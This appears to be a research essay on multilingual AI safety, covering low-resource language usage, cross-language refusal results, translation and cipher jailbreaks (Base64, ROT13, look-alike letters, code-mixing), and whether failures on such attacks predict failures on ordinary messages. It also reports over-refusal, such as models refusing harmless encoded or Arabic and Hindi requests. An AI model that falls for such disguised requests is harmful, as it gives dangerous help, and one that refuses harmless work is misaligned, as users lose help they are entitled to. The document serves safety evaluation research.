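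| Language | Share of turns, WildChat | Share of turns, LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.94% | 78.00% |
| Chinese | 13.38% | 2.46% |
| Russian | 11.61% | 2.77% |
| French | 3.42% | 1.52% |
| Spanish | 2.66% | 2.38% |
| German | 1.30% | 1.54% |
| All others | 14.69% | 11.34% |

If the labels are right, low-resource languages make up at most 14.7% of WildChat and 11.3% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The true shares are probably far smaller, because the last row also includes Portuguese, Japanese, Arabic and other languages with plenty of training text. Zhao and colleagues found 68 languages with more than 100 user messages each in WildChat, but 100 messages is about 0.004% of that log. WildChat's nine most common user locations are all outside Africa and South Asia.

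Commercial services have a broader mix of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, but Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in user share since July 2023. According to Search Engine Journal, the growth ranking covers languages with more than a million users as of June 2026. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese probably all fall below Deng and colleagues' 0.1% threshold. A language can grow quickly from a small base and still make up a tiny share of traffic, and these figures don't give a total for low-resource languages.

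Anthropic's usage figures are mostly by country. In its September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic reported that use of Claude in Singapore was 4.6 times what the country's working-age population would predict, compared with 0.36 times in Indonesia, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. Because of its large population, India still accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to an Anthropic brief. The gap between countries isn't closing. PPC Land reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person had 48% of all population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier.

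A country's share of usage doesn't measure a language's share. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that early users in poorer countries are probably wealthier people, who may speak English, Chinese or French. Much of India's use of Claude could be in English.

No known study reports what share of messages in any low-resource language is harmful, and Zhao and colleagues' toxicity figures combine all languages. Toxicity filters couldn't reliably measure this share because they often can't process these languages. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), which presents a multilingual jailbreak detector, states that scarce training data makes jailbreaks harder to distinguish from harmless prompts in low-resource languages.

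No known log separates machine-translated prompts from native writing either, but WildChat contains some clues. Zhao and colleagues released each user's country, browser languages and hashed IP address, which make it possible to link some conversations by the same person. A researcher could look for someone who asked a harmful question in English, was refused, and then asked it again in Zulu, which would be good evidence of a deliberate attack. A single Zulu message from a browser set to English would be weak evidence, because many Zulu speakers use English software.

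### Safety results from 2025 and 2026

AI companies publish safety test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic broke down its results for seven languages. It sent the models harmful requests, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see whether the models refused too often.

| Language | Harmful requests handled safely, Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful requests handled safely, Opus 4.6 | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.6 |
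|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.60% | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| French | 98.46% | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Arabic | 98.19% | 99.87% | 1.09% |
| Russian | 98.04% | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Hindi | 97.92% | 99.78% | 1.06% |
| Chinese | 97.34% | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| Korean | 97.09% | 99.72% | 0.82% |

English was the safest of the seven languages for Sonnet 4.5 and the least safe for Opus 4.6, but every other language scored within about 1.5 percentage points of English for both models. Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests in Arabic and Hindi nearly three times as often as in English, so greater overall caution may explain part of its higher safety scores in those two languages.

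None of these seven languages is low-resource. Anthropic also created a harder set of harmful requests with less explicit wording, but tested it only in English.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers the same seven languages but gives only totals. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai, the model handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely, down from 96.34% for Opus 5. With them, it handled 99.53% safely. The totals could hide a weaker result in one language, because if all seven counted equally, 94.67% could mean 88% in one and about 96% in each of the others.

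The same card reports an average score of 94.0% on a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, including low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Neither card gives a refusal rate for any of the low-resource languages.

Government AI safety institutes have tested a wider range of languages on weaker models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by offices in Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The offices tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Human annotators counted an answer as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant.

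On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, all within about 10–15% of it. The lag affected Chinese and Japanese as well as languages with little training text. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking and prompt injection attempts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these attempts. The two models' Swahili results differed by as much as 31 points in some categories. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language on one model and 14 points below it on the other.

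Part of the gap may come from poor writing. The models produced more gibberish and invented facts in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, and an incoherent answer is unacceptable even if it could not help anyone do harm. Annotators had a separate label for some of these cases. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests based on free-form answers often fail to separate safety from basic grammatical failure. It avoids the problem by giving the model fixed answers and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them.

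Automated grading is another source of error. Vij and colleagues found that an AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, which is at least as large as most of the differences between languages. In most of these disagreements, the model had given harmful information after a warning, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. The published rates use the human labels, so this error doesn't affect them, but it could affect larger studies such as *IndicSafe* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to judge ten models in 12 South Asian languages.

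These results suggest that the gap has nearly closed for Anthropic's strongest models in major languages and was still around 10–15% for some open-weight models. The two results come from different prompts and scoring rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure Anthropic's lead. There is little public evidence on whether the strongest closed models still have a gap in languages such as Zulu or Yoruba. In October, *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which extends English tests to 11 languages, found that performance was still weaker in lower-resource languages and that refusal patterns varied by model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues as evidence of a persistent gap between the languages that safety researchers study and those that people use with deployed models.

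Models may also respond differently to cover stories in different languages. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude is warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more inclined to question assumptions in English and Russian. Claude might therefore be less likely to question a false claim of permission, the method most known attackers used, when it is written in Hindi. But Anthropic's finding is about general style and doesn't show whether this happens.

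### Translated prompts and native writing

Nearly all of these tests were translated from English prompts. Using the same requests makes languages easy to compare, but the translations may not resemble what speakers of these languages type.

Translation quality seems to matter little. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, GPT-3.5's unsafe rate rose from 10.19% to 11.15%, or about 27 more unsafe answers out of 2,835. An attacker who didn't speak the language could therefore use Google Translate without reducing the attack's success rate. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines whether bad translation could explain why safety training burdens users more in some languages than in others. Native speakers rated 50 of GPT-4o's translations in each language for naturalness and faithfulness, and none received the lowest score on either scale. Automatic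 quality scores also differed little between the best and worst languages. The paper reasonably concludes that translation quality is unlikely to explain the gap.

Some individual prompts are still flawed after translation. The reviewers for *IndicSafe* checked 720 translations and replaced 28 (3.9%), including five of the 60 they checked in Tamil. In the joint test, machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. Even an accurate translation can change what a prompt tests. One prompt involved copying "The Waste Land", but the Cantonese annotators were judging by Canadian law, under which T.S. Eliot's copyright had expired, so the request was harmless.

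Comparing human and machine translation also does not settle the main question, because Deng and colleagues' translators worked from sentences written by English speakers. Someone asking their own question in a low-resource language might mention a local drug, scam or ethnic insult that appears in no English test. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, notes that the same answer can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on local institutions and who the likely attackers are.

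*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison by examining models' internal activity as they process literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture. Within each language, the two kinds of prompt produced very similar patterns of activity, but neither was closely connected to the patterns that English safety training relies on. This suggests that literal translations can reveal a weakness that also affects more natural prompts. The evidence is correlational, and the adapted prompts came from researchers rather than users, so it doesn't show how often real speakers get harmful answers.

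Translated tests are least like ordinary use when people mix languages or change script. Many South Asians write Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters on their phones and switch to English within a sentence. A translation program normally produces one language in its standard script, so translated tests contain almost none of this writing. The Frontier Model Forum brief lists mixed languages and changes of script, which are ordinary habits for these speakers, among the ways to attack a model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites research by Yoo and colleagues in which models handled the same content differently when it mixed languages, so results in standard Hindi may not apply to this kind of writing.

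No known study has checked whether translated prompts or prompts originally written in the language better predict failures in a real log. Machine translation is probably good enough to show that a model refuses less reliably in Swahili than in English, since human translation gave nearly the same result. Prompts originally written in Swahili should give a better estimate of how often Swahili speakers receive harmful answers, because they include local subjects and everyday spelling. Researchers could test this by asking speakers to write prompts from a short description of a situation, without an English sentence to translate, and comparing both these and translated prompts with reviewed conversations from a working service.

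### Whether rare attacks make it a low priority

The expected-harm formula needs separate entries for speakers and attackers. In this invented example, a service receives a billion messages, 10 million of them from speakers of low-resource languages. Of the speakers' messages, 10,000 are requests the model should refuse or redirect. Only 100 of the billion messages are deliberate translation attacks. The model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in these languages and to 1% in English, close to GPT-4's rates in 2023.

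| | Speakers | Deliberate translators |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful answers at 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmful answers if the rate were 1%, as in English | 100 | 1 |
| Extra harmful answers | 900 | 9 |

If the translators all stopped, 99% of the extra harmful answers would remain. Translators and speakers would account for equal extra harm only if the answers translators received were 100 times as harmful on average. That is possible if some translators want weapons. But the harm to speakers doesn't depend on anyone attacking the service, so a low count of deliberate attacks is a poor reason to ignore the weakness.

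A better argument for giving it low priority is that English has far more traffic. If the other 990 million messages in the example included harmful requests at the same rate and the model failed on 1% of them, it would give about 9,900 harmful answers. A company trying to reduce the total as quickly as possible might start with English. But low-resource languages would account for about 9% of the harmful answers and only 1% of the messages, and a person asking for help with self-harm in one of them would be ten times as likely to get a harmful reply as someone asking in English.

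Reducing that risk may take relatively little training data. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 50 English training examples from a small set of seed examples and translate them into the nine test languages, then trained the model on all 500. Its rate of unsafe answers without role-play fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. They measured this improvement in the same languages they had trained it on, so it doesn't show that other languages would benefit. Using a larger share of safety examples also made the model less accurate on general tests. Speakers also lose out when a model refuses harmless questions, as Opus 4.6's refusals in Arabic and Hindi illustrate. Tests of any fix should therefore measure both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless questions, preferably on prompts that speakers wrote themselves.

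## Whether failure on constructed inputs predicts failure on ordinary ones

The diagnostic view depends on the prediction that models that fail on ciphers also fail more often on unusual messages from ordinary users. Researchers could check this by giving many models both kinds of input and seeing whether the same models do badly on both. Image researchers ran a similar test on a large scale in 2020 and found little connection. No known study has done this for language models with real users' messages, but several have tested parts of the prediction.

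### The result for image classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The constructed shifts included blur, noise, simulated fog and small adversarial changes to the pixels. The natural shifts came from seven sets of unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a newly collected reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

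A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, so two kinds of robustness can look related when both only reflect general accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from the standard test

The expected accuracy comes from a trend line through 78 models that had no special robustness training. If models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 70% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

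Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. A correlation of 0.24 means one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

Classifiers trained against adversarial changes were a partial exception, because they were also steadier across neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But the training lowered their general accuracy so much that, on average, they still did worse on the hardest frames than similar models without it.

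Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted robustness to new photographs better than the overall average did. But training a classifier on blurred or brightened images did not make it much more robust to new photographs. A constructed test can therefore help predict other failures even if training on it doesn't prevent them. Larger and more varied training data was the only remedy that helped with several natural shifts, and it helped only modestly. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6% to 7.5%.

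Taori and colleagues consider adversarial examples a security problem and did not want their results to discourage work on them. Their finding is evidence against using adversarial tests to predict everyday reliability.

### Why language models might differ

A language model that gives a useful answer to a harmful Base64 request has interpreted the request correctly, unlike an image classifier that mislabels a blurred photograph. If the model's refusals depend on familiar wording, as the diagnostic view holds, its failures on constructed and ordinary inputs could be more closely related than they are in image recognition.

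Performance on constructed and ordinary inputs may also be linked in models that reason before answering. These models can rewrite a strange message in plain English before deciding whether to refuse, which would help with both ciphers and badly misspelled messages.

Failure on constructed inputs may also be a weak predictor of failure on ordinary ones. A cipher prompt usually includes instructions to decode the text and reply in a certain way, and those instructions, which ordinary messages lack, may cause some of the failures. Taori and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Belinkov and Bisk that compared artificial and natural word substitutions in language systems and found that robustness to one carried over only slightly to the other. Those systems were far less capable than current chatbots, so the result is only weak evidence about chatbots today.

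### Training on plain requests, testing on disguised ones

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that relies on reasoning. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model the relevant safety rules along with each prompt and collected responses whose reasoning referred to those rules. Next, it removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the prompts and responses, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a second model, given the rules, scored the answers.

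In OpenAI's published example, a user asks the o1 model in ROT13 how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, notes that the user is trying to trick it, compares the request with the policy and refuses. If a model handles ciphers this way, its refusal depends on the decoded meaning, as it should under the diagnostic view.

The accompanying research paper tested this idea by leaving encoded and non-English examples out of the safety training and then measuring refusals on both. OpenAI says the method generalises strongly to unfamiliar safety situations, but doesn't give results by encoding or language in its announcement. Success on this test would show that refusals learned from plain English can extend to ciphers, but not that a model which fails on ciphers will also fail on ordinary messages, because that requires comparing models that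 do well with models that do badly.

OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, which contains unencoded requests that only sound dangerous, so they don't test whether a model refuses harmless encoded requests.

More recently, OpenAI trained models to show beneficial traits and found that they also became harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with adversarial prompts. This suggests that some improvements in general behaviour carry over to behaviour under attack. Again, the transfer is from ordinary behaviour to attacks, whereas the diagnostic view requires evidence that attack results predict ordinary behaviour.

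Results for languages are less encouraging. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found that safety training in English alone was not enough to protect other languages. Attacks in low-resource languages remained notably more successful after English-only training, while balanced training in 12 languages worked best. Closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech, tended to improve or worsen together. If ciphers follow the same pattern, failure on one cipher may predict failures on similar ciphers but reveal little about failures in Swahili.

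Training on refusals can make a model easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, smaller models learned from a larger model's safe refusals, and jailbreak success rose for every smaller model, by up to 16.6 percentage points. In languages left out of the training, the effect varied by model.

### Comparisons across models

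The closest language-model equivalents of the image study compare one researcher-made test with another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran several safety tests on up to 22 models, including AgentHarm, which measures whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks. Across 19 models, those that complied more often on AgentHarm also tended to comply more often with jailbreak prompts (a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge). This is fairly strong evidence that compliance with harmful requests is partly a general trait. But researchers wrote both sets of prompts, and both tests measure the same kind of failure.

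The same study shows that a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64 with scores on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Whether existing tests predict results on new prompts also depends on how they are scored. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a combined score from nine existing safety tests with results on newly generated adversarial prompts, and the two rankings of models had a correlation of about −0.04. The combined score included refusal tests, which all correlated positively with the new prompts, and tests that run a moderation tool on the model's output, which correlated negatively. A model that refuses nearly everything harmful gives a moderation tool little to flag, and it received a low score on those tests.

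Chance also affects which jailbreaks work. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with small models pretrained on 25 different collections of text. Each collection had three pretraining runs that differed only in the random starting point and the order of the data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They recorded how often each of these failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

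| What two models had in common | Correlation between the prompts that broke them |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining text, different run | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining text and run | 0.779 |

When two models were pretrained on the same text in separate runs, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both only 27% of the time. Morse code's success against one model may therefore be an accident of that pretraining run. A model's overall failure rate depended more on the pretraining text, which accounted for about 49% of the variation (with a wide margin of error, from 12% to 70%). An average over many disguises should therefore be better evidence of a developer's methods than success with any single cipher.

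*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly traces some unsafe behaviour in models trained with OpenAI's deliberative alignment method to the base model, as it was before safety training.

### Refusing anything encoded

A model can pass a cipher test without recognising harm. If it learns to refuse any message that looks encoded, it will refuse every harmful Base64 request in the test, but also a developer's question about a Base64-encoded email attachment. The model has learned to react to another surface feature, so its perfect score gives no reason to expect better judgment on requests written in dialect or with misspellings.

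Maple and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason some large models in the MLCommons benchmark did better under attack than on plain prompts. R-Judge has a similar weakness, because a program that answers "unsafe" to every question scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The control is simple: send harmless requests in the same encoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did this with four small open-weight models. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then with look-alike letters from other alphabets. The difference between the two refusal rates is the harm gap:

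harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

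Llama refused harmful encoded requests most often, which is the usual measure. However, its responses to harmless requests show that its refusals of encoded text did not depend on whether the request was harmful. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests but still distinguished most of them from harmless ones.

The encoded prompts also contained a template that announced the encoding and asked the model to work with it. Zhang and colleagues put the same template around unaltered text. Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, so it was mostly reacting to the announcement. Qwen refused only 12%, so its extra refusals on encoded prompts came from the altered letters.

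Results also differed between encodings. When requests were written in Unicode's mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones. Mistral refused all of them because it couldn't read the letters. A good control therefore has to check that the model can decode the text. Otherwise, refusals caused by poor decoding will look like excessive caution.

Filters can make the same error. Maskey and colleagues added a filter to GPT-4o that blocks statistically unlikely text. The share of harmless Caesar-cipher texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly fell from 90% to 10%, and the share of harmful instructions fell from 76% to 6%. When Llama Guard checked GPT-4o's decoded output instead, the shares were 91% for harmless texts and 7% for harmful instructions. Checking the decoded text separated harmful from harmless content, which the first filter failed to do,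 although decoding a harmful instruction is not the same as following it.

The harm gap also provides limited evidence about the diagnostic view's prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had published from three stages of its safety and instruction training. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points with look-alike letters. The nearly equal gains suggest that better judgment on plain requests carried over to encoded ones. However, almost all of the plain-text gain came between the first and second stages, while most of the encoded gain came between the second and third. This difference in timing makes a single shared cause less certain, though it could be partly noise because there were only 100 requests of each kind.

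Across the four models, the plain and encoded harm gaps correlate at about 0.11. The 95% range runs from about −0.95 to 0.97, so four models are far too few to interpret this correlation. The plain requests also came from a benchmark, so a larger sample would still not test ordinary users' messages.

### What would support or refute the prediction

A direct test would measure each model's harm gap twice, once averaged over many ciphers and encodings the model can read, and once on messages that real users wrote without trying to get past a safeguard, such as questions in dialect, mixed languages or Zulu. Researchers could take these messages from a reviewed chat log, send the same ones to every model, and have people judge the answers.

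They would also need to adjust for each model's harm gap in plain English and its general ability, as Taori and colleagues adjusted for accuracy on standard photographs. Otherwise, a strong correlation might show only that models from careful developers do well on everything. If nearly all the models scored close to 100%, their scores would vary too little for the correlation to be informative.

Random error in the scores makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

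corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

A score's reliability is the correlation expected between repeated measurements of the same models. If reliability were 0.8 for the cipher score and 0.5 for the user-message score, and the observed correlation between the two scores were 0.4, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be about 0.63.

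The number of models determines how much a result can establish. These are approximate 95% ranges for the true correlation, before any correction for noise, which would widen them:

| Independent models | Observed correlation of 0 | Observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Any cut-off is a matter of judgment, but a correlation of 0.5 or more across about 100 models would be good support for the prediction, since the true value would probably be above 0.3. A correlation near zero across 100 models would refute the prediction for most practical purposes. The true value would probably be below 0.2, so cipher scores would account for less than 4% of the variation in how models handle unusual messages from users. With 20 models, the test could still be moderately useful even if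 the measured correlation were zero.

The hardest condition to meet would be that the models are independent. Chang and colleagues found that two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost exactly the same prompts, so several versions of Llama 3.1 would count as little more than one model. Their 150 models came from 75 separate runs, but each had only a billion parameters, so they probably couldn't read most ciphers. A researcher might find it easier to gather 50 capable open-weight models from separate runs than 100.

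A correlation would also not show whether fixing cipher failures helps ordinary users, as the blurred photographs showed. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model to tell harmful from harmless requests in cipher and another on the same requests in plain English, then compare the two on users' messages. They would need to repeat this with several base models, because the same safety training can affect each differently.
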